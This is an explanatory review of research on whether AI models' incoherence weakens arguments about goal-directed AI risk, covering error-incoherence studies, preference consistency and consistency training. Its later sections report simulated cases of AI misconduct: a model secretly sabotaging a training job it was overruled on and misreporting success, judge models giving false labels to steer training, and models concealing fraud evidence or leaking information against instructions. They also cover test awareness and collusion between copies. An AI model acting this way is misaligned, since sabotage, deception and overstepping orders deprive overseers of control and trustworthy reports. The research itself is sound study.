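In summer 2025, Hägele and colleagues tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and several sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3. The models answered graduate-level science and general-knowledge questions, repaired real software, and answered questions about their own attitudes to things like being switched off. The team collected at least 30 attempts at each question. In an extreme case, a question about being disconnected had two possible answers, and Sonnet 4 switched between them on almost every attempt.

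Hägele and colleagues found that error-incoherence was higher when models reasoned for longer or took more actions. This held for every task and model they tested, and they call it their most robust finding.

Question difficulty might explain why answers vary more when models reason longer. Models think longer about hard questions, and if those questions have several tempting wrong answers, they could also produce varied mistakes. Difficulty doesn't always raise error-incoherence, though. In the table above, a model that slips from nine right answers to six has a lower error-incoherence, because it keeps making the same mistake. To control for difficulty, Hägele and colleagues divided the attempts at each science question into a shorter half and a longer half. The two halves were about equally accurate, but error-incoherence was much higher in the longer half.

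That rules out the simplest version of the worry, but another remains. On some questions, a short argument may lead to only one plausible answer, while longer arguments could lead to any of four. Longer attempts would then produce more varied answers for any reasoner. The link between length and varied mistakes is well supported, but it isn't clear that thinking for longer causes them.

Another of the team's results suggests that longer reasoning doesn't itself make models less coherent. When they gave the models a larger reasoning budget, accuracy improved and error-incoherence fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4. A model that takes unusually long over a question may be confused by it, and that confusion may cause both the long reasoning and the incoherence.

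Averaging several attempts helped much more. The team collected 320 answers from o4-mini to each science question and averaged them in groups of up to 32. The variance fell in inverse proportion to group size, while the bias stayed the same. For the model that is right six times in ten, averaging four attempts would cut the variance from 0.48 to 0.12 and error-incoherence from 0.6 to 0.27. However, averaging can't correct an irreversible action that an agent has already taken, such as deleting the wrong database.

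### Larger models

The results on size are mixed. Hägele and colleagues grouped the general-knowledge questions by how long the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model reasoned about them, then compared Qwen3 models of different sizes on each group. Larger models had less bias and less variance. On the easy questions, variance fell faster than bias, so the remaining mistakes were more consistent. On the hardest questions, bias fell faster, so the larger models made fewer but more varied mistakes.

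Google's Gemma 3 models gave similar results. *Anthropic's “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case* points out that their error-incoherence fell with size in four of the five groups of questions and rose only slightly in the hardest group. Meta's Llama 3 models showed no rise even in the hardest group. The post therefore objects to the “Hot Mess” abstract, which stresses that larger models were more incoherent "in several settings". That complaint about emphasis seems fair, but the results do fit the paper's weaker claim that size alone doesn't reliably make mistakes more consistent.

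Their case for the stronger claim depends on two other comparisons, neither of which involved large language models answering questions. One trained small networks to imitate an optimiser, a program that searches for the lowest point of a mathematical function. The function was shaped like a four-dimensional valley that curved 50 times more sharply in one direction than in another. A conventional program moved downhill from 20,000 random starting points in short steps of equal length. Networks with 47,000 to 5 million parameters then learned to predict the program's next step from its current position.

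Hägele and colleagues tested each network by running it for 2,048 steps on its own predictions from each of 4,096 starting points. They measured bias as the distance from the lowest point to the network's average final position, and variance as how widely its final positions scattered. Both were smaller in larger networks, but bias fell much faster with size. The researchers conclude that the networks learned the right objective sooner than they learned to pursue it reliably.

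This experiment comes closest of any in the paper to testing goal-directedness. The networks always took the step to which they assigned the highest probability, so the scatter came from their different starting points, and a goal-directed system should reach the same place from all of them. But according to the LessWrong post, a small network's bias came from a lack of ability. A network that gets stuck halfway down the valley hasn't adopted that point as its goal. Every network was also given examples of the right goal being pursued correctly, so the experiment doesn't show what a network would learn from examples that left the goal unclear.

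### Sohl-Dickstein's survey

The other comparison was Sohl-Dickstein's 2023 survey, which tested the idea that more intelligent agents behave less coherently. Six scientists ranked 60 animals, people, organisations and machine-learning models by coherence, and five others ranked them by intelligence. No one did both rankings, and Sohl-Dickstein didn't tell the raters what he expected to find. Within each group (living creatures, organisations and machine-learning models), those ranked higher for intelligence tended to be ranked lower for coherence. The raters also judged machine-learning models far less coherent than living creatures of similar intelligence.

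Sohl-Dickstein called the survey a pilot experiment and suggested one way it could mislead. A crow might be as coherent as a sea anemone but look more confused because we understand fewer of its actions. The survey therefore can't distinguish incoherent behaviour from behaviour that is hard to explain.

One commenter on the LessWrong post thought the raters had noticed something real, since Google is probably less coherent now than when it had fewer than ten employees, though it can do far more. The commenter suggested distinguishing "relative coherence", how well a system's parts work together compared with how well they could, from "absolute coherence", the ability to put many things together. A large company with several competing messaging apps has less relative coherence than a start-up that coordinates everything its ten employees do, but it may still have more absolute coherence. Growth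 can therefore reduce relative coherence while increasing absolute coherence, and the survey's question didn't specify which the raters should judge.

### What the team changed

The LessWrong post's main objection was to the word "incoherence", because a broken model can score as coherent and a nearly perfect one as incoherent. For example, a model with a variance of one in a thousand and a bias of one in a million has very little error, but it counts as extremely incoherent because almost all of that error is variance.

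The post also disputes the paper's theoretical reason for expecting inconsistent mistakes. Language models produce their output step by step. Hägele and colleagues argue that very few possible systems of this kind steadily pursue a fixed objective, so building one should take considerable effort. The post replies that very few of them write grammatical English either, yet training produced models that do. AI companies are working hard to make models reliable on long tasks, which should reduce both parts of the error, but it isn't obvious which will fall faster.

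After the criticism, Hägele and colleagues replaced "incoherence" with "error-incoherence" in their paper's abstract, though the conference listing still has the old word. In their blog post, they also changed "Scale doesn't imply supercoherence" to "Scale doesn't imply errors will be more coherent". They added that their method needs clear targets, such as the right answer to a question, which limits what it can measure about open-ended or hidden goals.

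### Why preferences show a different trend

The paper doesn't contradict *Utility Engineering*. A choice between a kayak and a horse has no right answer, so it has no error to split into bias and variance. Mazeika and colleagues also asked about each pair of outcomes many times and fitted utilities to all the answers. This removes much of the variation between attempts, as averaging did for o4-mini. A larger model could therefore fit a utility function better even if its individual answers still varied.

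The findings about reasoning are compatible too. Tak and colleagues found that models obeyed the axioms more often when they reasoned before answering, and Ajayi and colleagues found that reasoning usually reduced contradictions between preferences. Both compared models with reasoning on and off. In the closest equivalent in *The Hot Mess of AI*, larger reasoning budgets also made most models slightly more consistent. Hägele and colleagues found the opposite trend when they compared questions and attempts on which a model happened to reason for longer with those on which it reasoned more briefly.

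### Training for accuracy

Training may matter more than size, because developers choose what to reward. In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) generated about 52,000 forecasting questions from news articles, such as who would be the next prime minister of Ukraine. They then used reinforcement learning to train the 8-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 to answer such questions. In reinforcement learning, a model tries many answers and training makes the rewarded ones more likely.

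For each question, the model gave one answer and a probability q that it was right. One part of its reward was for being right. The other part was 1 − (1 − q)² for a right answer and −q² for a wrong one. If the answer has a 70 percent chance of being right, the expected value of this second part is 0.49 when the model states 0.7 but only 0.45 when it states 0.9, so exaggerating its confidence lowers its expected reward.

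Chandak and colleagues trained a model with a reward that never compared its answers to related questions. They then ran Paleka and colleagues' consistency checks on its long-term forecasts and found that it still contradicted itself less than before training. The profit a bettor could make from its contradictions fell by about 15 percent, and a second measure of inconsistency fell by 4 percent. Chandak and colleagues call these improvements large, which seems generous, because the probabilities the model gave to an event and its negation became less consistent. Paleka and colleagues had achieved their biggest gain on this check when they adjusted a forecaster's answers directly to remove contradictions.

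Rewarding a model for accuracy should make it somewhat more coherent, since removing a contradiction in the right way always makes credences more accurate. But the gain in accuracy may be tiny, as it was for the incoherent rain forecaster, and a model in training can usually gain far more by learning about the weather.

### Training for self-consistency

Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that many contradictions persist because developers score a model's answers one at a time. If a model praises a poem when the user says they wrote it and criticises the same poem when they say they didn't, each answer may look reasonable until someone compares the two. They propose rewarding models for consistent answers to related prompts, alongside the usual rewards for good answers. They also cite an experiment in which this kind of training made a model's tendency to flatter users worse,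 since answers can be consistent but wrong.

In *Self-CTRL*, Pres, Ruis and colleagues (2026) trained models so that their descriptions of their own behaviour matched what they did, which is a broader kind of consistency than obeying the axioms. In one experiment, they taught a model to produce flips from 100 named coins, each with its own chance of heads, but told it the chances for only 50. The model could imitate the other coins without being able to state their chances of heads. The team then used 40 of these other coins to reward the model for stating chances that made its own flips likely.

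On the ten held-out coins, the match between the model's stated chances and its flips rose from 0.24 to 0.64, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always stating the average. A model that had learned the true chances for all 90 other coins scored 0.62. So training can help a model report a probability that already governs its output, which is encouraging for anyone hoping to learn a model's beliefs by asking.

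The other experiment concerned refusals. Llama 3.1 8B wrote that it would not respond to requests involving discrimination, but then complied with a request to argue that people should ignore non-Western thinkers. Pres and colleagues tried to close such gaps in two ways:

- They trained the model's descriptions to fit its behaviour. Another AI model read each description and wrote requests that Llama should refuse if the description was accurate. Llama refused 36 percent of these before the training and 92 percent after it.
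- They trained the model's behaviour to fit its descriptions. The share of attempts to get harmful answers that succeeded fell from 15 percent to 0.5 percent, but the model also refused 10 percent of harmless requests, up from 1 percent.

The first approach is more useful for learning about a model, because it tries to make the report more accurate without changing the behaviour. If researchers have trained the behaviour to fit the report, a match between the two mostly shows that the training worked.

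Both approaches can fail when consistency is too easy to achieve. A model that refuses every request and says that it does so is perfectly consistent. In early attempts, models often settled on "be safe" as the principle for every situation, and almost any behaviour fits that principle. The team had to add a penalty for unnecessary refusals and a jury of AI judges with different ethical outlooks, who would tend to disagree about whether an answer complied with a vague rule.

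### Training against a bettor

In September 2026, Dragonevskiy reported experiments that trained a model directly against incoherent probabilities by reducing its reward whenever a bettor could guarantee a profit against it. The bettor combined only two answers at a time, because checking a large set of linked probabilities for every contradiction can take an impractical amount of computation. The penalty was the guaranteed profit from those two answers. For example, if the model gave a claim a probability of 0.7 in one format and 0.3 in another, the penalty was half the difference, or 0.2.

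Dragonevskiy measured three sizes of Qwen 2.5 before any training. When all the questions were in the same format, the median profit was 0.024 for the model with 1.5 billion parameters and almost zero for those with 3 billion and 7 billion. Much of this apparent growth in coherence with scale was overconfidence. The larger two models gave nearly every claim a probability close to 0 or 1, and a model that gives 1 to a claim and 0 to its negation is coherent even if the claim is false.

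The trend disappeared when a Russian yes-or-no question was compared with an English true-or-false version of it. The average profit was 0.151 for the smallest model, 0.021 for the middle one and 0.064 for the largest. The largest model was consistent about capital cities, but on questions about which of two rivers is longer, the median profit from its reworded and negated answers was 0.48 out of a maximum of 0.5.

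The first attempt at training, on the smallest model, cut the median profit from a claim and its negation from 0.237 to 0.003. But half of the training runs went wrong. Some models gave every claim a probability of 0.5, while others gave extreme probabilities that agreed with one another and had little to do with the truth. Dragonevskiy then added a Brier score on claims whose truth was known. These are the profits available against the smallest model after different kinds of training:

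| Training | Claim and its negation (median) | Same claim in two formats (average) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.237 | 0.097 |
| Facts only | 0.282 | 0.116 |
| Facts and Brier score | 0.118 | 0.137 |
| Facts, Brier score and betting penalty | 0.0015 | 0.041 |

The penalty did not reduce the model's accuracy on new factual questions, which was 85 percent, compared with 83 percent after training on facts only. The method also worked on Phi-3.5-mini, a Microsoft model, and most of the improvement there carried over to a phrasing of negations not used in training. At 7 billion parameters, one of four runs collapsed, although a few further runs with different settings did not.

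Chandak and colleagues found that training a model on forecasts made it somewhat more coherent as a side effect. In Dragonevskiy's experiments, training on facts raised accuracy from 55 to 83 percent without making the model any more coherent. Adding the Brier score helped with negations, perhaps because it scored both a claim and its negation against the truth, but only the betting penalty made answers agree across formats. Dragonevskiy's models were small and answered simple, formulaic questions, so larger ones may behave differently. Still, the results give little reason to expect that improving a model's answers will make it more coherent when training doesn't compare one answer with another.

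## Does incoherence in current models weaken the case for goal-directed AI risk?

Models that contradict themselves can still be very capable, and training that makes them more accurate doesn't reliably make them more coherent. Some researchers find this reassuring because they take it as evidence that capability doesn't bring coherence. They argue that we therefore have less reason to expect future systems to single-mindedly pursue one goal, and less reason to fear that they will pursue the wrong one.

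In 2023, Sohl-Dickstein argued that the usual story of AI catastrophe assumes a machine far more coherent than any person or institution. But when language models do something unexpected, he wrote, it is almost never because they have a clear goal of their own. They do something ill-conceived, and a small change to the prompt might have led them to do something else.

### How much the evidence should count

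As a proof, the argument fails, because nobody claimed that every gain in capability brings coherence at once. It does better as an argument about probability. Suppose an observer has a credence of 0.6 that capability brings coherence. The observer thinks that models as incoherent as today's had a 0.4 chance of appearing if that is true, and a 0.8 chance if it is false. By Bayes' rule, the observer's credence should fall to

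(0.6 × 0.4) / (0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.8) = 0.43

If today's incoherence was equally likely either way, the credence should stay at 0.6. The figures are invented, but they show how critics can dispute the argument, either by saying that we should have expected incoherent models at this stage anyway or by saying that the danger never depended on coherence.

In a comment on *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, one reader defended the paper's argument. A common fear is that training will give an AI a general ability to achieve goals without settling which goals it has. Such an AI should fail consistently, because it would be competently pursuing the wrong goal. For example, a program that was supposed to fetch a coin in a video game learned to run to the right instead. Scattered failures suggest that a model is confused rather than competently pursuing another goal. The post's author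 replied that a scheming AI could also look scattered but friendly while researchers were measuring it.

Greater capability might even create new contradictions in an agent's preferences. Bales notes that many animals come closer to satisfying the axioms than people do, perhaps because people draw finer distinctions. An agent that distinguishes 10 outcomes has 120 sets of three in which its preferences could form a cycle, while one that distinguishes 100 has 161,700.

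### Systems that outthink their observers

Yudkowsky predicted on Arbital only that strongly optimised systems would avoid contradictions that people could foresee. Researchers can still predict many of the contradictions in current models, such as those that appear when they ask about an event and its negation in separate conversations. That suggests these models haven't yet been optimised strongly enough for the prediction to apply, so their incoherence doesn't refute it.

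That is a fair reading of the prediction, but if no observation made before AI outthinks us can count against it, none can support it either. The prediction then rests entirely on the argument about waste, in which Thornley and Shah found serious gaps. Optimisation also comes in degrees, so if a great deal of it removes nearly all contradictions, a moderate amount should already remove the most obvious and wasteful ones. The evidence for such a trend is mixed.

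Sohl-Dickstein accepts that the trend he proposed could reverse. A sufficiently intelligent system might examine its own behaviour and make itself more coherent, as people may do when they form organisations with a mission. If intelligence and coherence start to rise together, he suggests treating that as a warning sign. This sign would be useful only with a better measure of coherence than his survey.

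### Incoherence that costs nothing

An agent may have no reason to fix a contradiction that never causes it a loss. AI Impacts lists four conditions for an agent to reform itself: it can detect the problem, the likely loss is large enough to matter, the loss motivates it to change, and it can alter its own preferences. Suppose a chatbot prefers a kayak to a horse, a horse to a bicycle and a bicycle to a kayak, each in a separate conversation. It can't compare the conversations, loses nothing from the inconsistency, and can't retrain itself. Its developer could retrain it but would gain little.

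Harmless contradictions seem to persist in people too. In *How Bad Is Incoherence?*, Arkes, Gigerenzer and Hertwig searched the literature for evidence that intransitive choices turn people into money pumps. They found 107 articles, but none showed anyone being exploited repeatedly.

When experimenters do exploit a contradiction, people often correct it quickly. Some people choose lottery A, which offers a good chance of a small prize, over lottery B, which offers a small chance of a large one, but price A at $3 and B at $5. An experimenter can sell them B for $5, swap it for A, and buy A back for $3. Arkes and colleagues found four studies that tested the cost of these preference reversals. In one, the share of preferences that reversed fell from 33 percent to half that after three rounds of exploitation, and to below 5 percent after nine. In another, the number of reversals in one group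 fell from 55 to 1 after three transactions.

Incoherent beliefs can also be harmless. In *Does consistency predict accuracy of beliefs?*, Berg, Biele and Gigerenzer (2010) surveyed economists about a screening test for prostate cancer. Economists whose probabilities broke Bayes' rule tended to be more accurate than average, and the researchers found no evidence that inconsistency caused economic losses.

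So when a model contradicts itself on a questionnaire with nothing at stake, we learn little about how it would behave where contradictions led to losses. Dragonevskiy's experiments support this, since a model's contradictions nearly disappeared when training penalised them. An important difference is that the people in these studies learned from their own losses, while a model that doesn't remember earlier conversations will repeat a damaging mistake until somebody retrains it.

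Accepting this reply also means abandoning much of the original prediction. If coherence develops only where incoherence is penalized, a future AI might price shares perfectly and still contradict itself about whether it wants to keep running. We would then have no reason to expect a single goal to guide everything it does.

### Which agent is incoherent?

Two contradictory answers show incoherence only if the same agent gave both. With a language model, the agent might be the assistant character that developers trained, or a single run of the model, rather than the whole network.

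Averaging over runs can hide whether a model is consistent within each run. Imagine two models that must turn a dial one notch up or down at each of 100 steps. The first picks a direction at random at the start of each run and keeps to it. The second picks at random at every step. A researcher who looks at one step from each run will find that both models turn the dial up half the time, and may conclude that they are equally incoherent. But the first model always moves the dial 100 notches, while the second typically ends up about 10 notches from where it started, because the typical distance covered by random steps grows only with the square root of their number.

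In the replies to the LessWrong post, a member of the paper's team acknowledged this limit, writing that the team had compared errors across separate attempts and hadn't studied whether a model's errors within one transcript are correlated.

*Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) shows how much a model's behavior can differ between runs of the same simulation. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 works on the laptop of Marcus, a fictional founder who is closing his company and hiding from investors a $35,000 payment to himself. In 13 of 20 runs, the model created or changed company records in ways that could conceal evidence against him. In another run, it refused to send the investors a misleading notice. In yet another, it sent the notice, then found stronger evidence of fraud and told the lawyer handling the closure. After Marcus ordered it to stop, it warned the investors.

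In the last run, once GPT-5.5 had found the evidence, it worked against the fraud through several steps and over its user's objection. Someone who averaged these runs could reasonably conclude that the model has no settled attitude to fraud, but if we treat the last run as the agent, the average is weak evidence of how coherent that agent was.

A run can also lose its direction. The reader who defended the argument from incoherence pointed out that a system that picks its objective at random may forget it and pick a different one tomorrow, so that it never pursues anything consistently. But written records can help an agent keep the same objective. In another of the simulations, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro began with almost no history, read its own earlier objections to a project in the team's messages, and took up the cause again. The researchers had invented those messages, but a real agent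 working over many sessions would also have notes and messages to read.

Contradictions between runs are therefore less reassuring if we treat each run as a separate agent. Some dangers are also smaller in that case, because runs with different aims have less reason to cooperate and may undo one another's work.

### Steady pursuit in a single situation

An AI could do harm by pursuing one aim in one situation, whatever it preferred in other situations. One commenter on *The hot mess theory of AI misalignment*, the forum version of Sohl-Dickstein's essay, denied that most work on AI risk assumes AI will be less of a mess than people. The commenter was planning for systems about as messy as humans, at least at first.

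A study by Lynch and colleagues, published on Anthropic's alignment blog in July 2026, is directly relevant to this reply. The researchers tested 14 models from six companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, for serious misbehaviour. In most of the simulations, an AI auditor played the users and colleagues while the model under test worked with files, email and messages. The team ran each of these scenarios 20 times per model and had GPT-5.5 classify the results. Helping Marcus meant obeying a harmful request, but in three other scenarios, models acted against their instructions for reasons of their own.

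One of these concerned a fictional project to remove a model's internal representations of introspection. The agent had objected, and the project leader had overruled it. In the run that Lynch and colleagues describe in most detail, Gemini 3.1 Pro reasoned that if it cancelled the training job, the team would notice and restart it. It then found that the training program would load a file from a folder without checking it, so it put a file full of zeros there. Training appeared to work but removed nothing. Gemini reported success and admitted what it had done only when the project leader asked pointed questions.

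Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered in 19 of its 20 runs, 11 of them secretly. The other 11 models in this scenario interfered less often. Together, the 12 models interfered without permission in 100 of 240 runs and told the team in 88 of those.

Another test asked models to judge whether an AI in a transcript had followed its operator's instructions. It had refused on ethical grounds, so the correct label was "non-compliant". Some versions of the prompt said how developers would use the label in training. These are the percentages of answers in which two Anthropic models gave the wrong label:

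| What the prompt said | Claude Mythos Preview | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| The correct label will discourage such refusals | 85.6 | 74.4 |
| The wrong label will discourage compliance | 16.7 | 3.3 |
| Nothing about how the label will be used | 27.8 | 18.9 |
| The correct label will discourage such refusals, but the judge may decline to answer | 4.4 | 16.7 |

The transcripts were the same each time, so the stated consequences must have changed the answers. Most of the wrong labels disappeared when a judge could decline to give one. Opus 4.8 still gave a false label in one case out of six, even though it could have stayed honest by declining.

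In the remaining scenario, Claude Opus 4.5 learned that its company was about to publish a misleading safety result. Management told it to drop the matter, and the system blocked its email to outside auditors. Claude then gave a hesitant colleague evidence and helped her word a question for researchers at other companies. Models leaked the information themselves in only 9 of 260 runs.

These numbers don't measure how often deployed models misbehave. Lynch and colleagues deliberately searched for failures and refined their scenarios against particular models, so a low rate may only mean they hadn't found a scenario that makes that model fail. In 12 of the 20 runs of the sabotage scenario, Gemini's output also mentioned that it might be in a test. It secretly sabotaged the project in 7 of those 12 runs and in 4 of the other 8, too few runs to show whether considering this possibility affected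 its behavior. The researchers had also written the agent's earlier objections into the story, so Gemini may have been continuing a character they had given it.

The simulations do show that a model can work steadily towards an aim and change its methods when one seems blocked, even without a consistent ranking of kayaks and horses, and those abilities are enough for sabotage.

Coherent goals may not be enough to make an AI attempt a takeover. Thorstad (2026) points out in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* that an agent won't necessarily pursue power just because power would help it achieve its goals. Money would help Thorstad achieve many goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, the law and other people's welfare. To show that AI would disempower humanity, one would have to show that it cares little enough about the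 consequences to accept them in exchange for power.

On this view, a jumble of motives is a safeguard because each can restrain the others. This works only if a restraining motive is active at the right moment and strong enough to override the others. Gemini later wrote that it had put its own judgement of the experiment's safety above its instructions and had concealed its actions to avoid detection. Any competing commitment to honesty it may have had didn't prevent the sabotage.

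### Training for long tasks

One argument for expecting goal-directed AI does not depend on coherence theorems. Soares (2023), in *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things*, argues that an AI that can complete long, difficult tasks will tend to want things, at least as judged by its behaviour.

Suppose a company tells an agent to move ten years of records to a new system. Over the next month, passwords expire, a supplier goes out of business and a colleague sends the wrong files. Nobody could have written instructions for every obstacle, so the agent will finish only if it keeps finding new ways to reach the same result. Developers reward agents for doing this in training, and customers pay for agents that can. Shah's twitching robot would never get through such training, even though it is coherent.

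However, an agent can pursue a task persistently without having any goal beyond it. The agent moving the records might have no goal involving them once its user cancels the job. A system that only answered questions could help with a long project by suggesting the next step whenever someone asked. So training for long tasks gives us more reason to expect persistence than to expect lasting goals of the AI's own.

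Training can also instil something slightly different from what the developer wanted. Thorstad mentions a simulated agent that was rewarded for having few visibly dry tomatoes and learned to put a bucket over its head. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* describes a similar tendency in current models, which often try to look as though they have succeeded. It attributes much of this to a "kludge of motivations" that worked well in training rather than to one coherent goal.

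Thorstad doubts that mistakes like the one with the bucket will grow into catastrophic ones, because language models understand what people mean. He asked GPT-4o to imagine being a superintelligence whose only aim was to cure cancer quickly, and it refused to consider giving everyone tumours to speed up research. This is somewhat reassuring, but a model's answer about an imaginary case may not predict its behaviour. The Claude judges, for instance, often recognised that the AI in the transcript had refused but still labelled it compliant.

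Contradictions between separate conversations hardly affect the argument from long tasks. Evidence that models drift during a task would weaken it much more, and *The Hot Mess of AI* provides some evidence of this, since models' mistakes varied more when they took more actions. But developers have strong reasons to reduce that drift.

### Many motives, each tied to a situation

*Contra "Strong Coherence"*, a LessWrong post by DragonGod, argues that generally intelligent systems may not naturally pursue a single fixed goal. On this view, minds learn many values, each of which influences decisions in certain situations. Training strengthens the ways of thinking that led to success, but doesn't organise them around what it rewarded.

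DragonGod's main example in the post is evolution, which favoured animals that left more descendants but didn't produce animals that care only about descendants. Fear, play and friendship helped mammals survive and reproduce, and mammals now seem to value these things for their own sake. DragonGod accepts that avoiding waste can shape how an agent balances its values, but denies that it replaces them with a utility function. DragonGod calls all this low-confidence speculation and asks for experiments on which kinds of training make systems more coherent.

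*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) adds that strict maximisation is impossible in practice. A builder who replaces wood with metal to stop termites then has to worry about rust, and replacing the metal with concrete brings the risk of concrete rot. An AI that tried to remove every obstacle to its goal would face more possible plans than any physical computer could evaluate, so the paper concludes that it would almost certainly fail to exterminate humanity. This is a good objection to a perfect maximiser, but a dangerous AI could settle for a good enough plan, as Gemini did with its file of zeros.

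One commenter on DragonGod's post thought that an agent could be goal-directed and still have motives that apply only in certain situations. As the agent became more coherent, its motives would interfere less with one another, but it wouldn't want to replace them with one utility function, because that would conflict with the preferences it already has. People work this way to some extent. Someone can run a business with great determination and still have no formula for weighing profit against friendship.

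Another commenter worried that a loosely coherent AI might leave its own values alone but design a successor that judged every plan by one fixed goal. DragonGod replied that nobody knows how to design a capable maximiser, since we can produce sophisticated minds only through training. The commenter answered that one could put a trained mind inside a loop that scores its plans, and that although this would be inefficient, a sufficiently determined builder could improve it. If that is right, the incoherence of current models is better evidence about the first generation of advanced AI than about later ones.

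### How the risk changes

If AI systems remain incoherent, more of the harm they do will probably come from accidents. Hägele and colleagues expect failures that look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a goal nobody trained for. They recommend worrying relatively more about goals that developers reward by mistake, which a model could still pursue coherently.

Less coherent systems needn't be less powerful. Sohl-Dickstein estimates a system's effective capability by multiplying its total capability by the fraction it applies coherently. On an arbitrary scale, a system with a capability of 100 that applies half of it coherently has an effective capability of 50, while one with a capability of 400 that applies only a quarter of it has an effective capability of 100. According to *Notes on the hot mess theory of AI misalignment*, Sohl-Dickstein later said that losing control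 of a collection of messy systems was a worryingly plausible risk.

He also expected incoherence to be easier to notice, since a coherent AI with a hidden goal could cooperate until it turned on us. Incoherence in general is easier to notice, but a particular kind of harmful run can be rare enough for tests to miss. If a model leaks secrets in 5 percent of runs, 20 tests will miss the problem 36 percent of the time (0.95<sup>20</sup> = 0.36). In a million real runs of the same kind, it would leak secrets about 50,000 times.

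Incoherence does make it harder for several systems to carry out one plan. Lynch and colleagues worry that one AI could sabotage a training run and another AI with the same objection could decline to report it. Suppose the first would sabotage the run in 10 percent of cases and the second would stay silent in 10 percent. If the two behaviors are independent, they will occur together in 1 percent of cases. If the shared objection leads to both in the same cases, they will occur together in 10 percent. Copies of a model that reliably cared about the same thing would therefore be more dangerous together than copies whose concerns varied from run to run.

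The same variation makes measured preferences less useful for anticipating harm. A utility function fitted to GPT-5.5's average behaviour might show that the model somewhat prefers protecting Marcus, but it would be little help in predicting the run in which the model contacted his investors against his orders. To prevent an action like that, Marcus would have needed control over which messages could leave his laptop.
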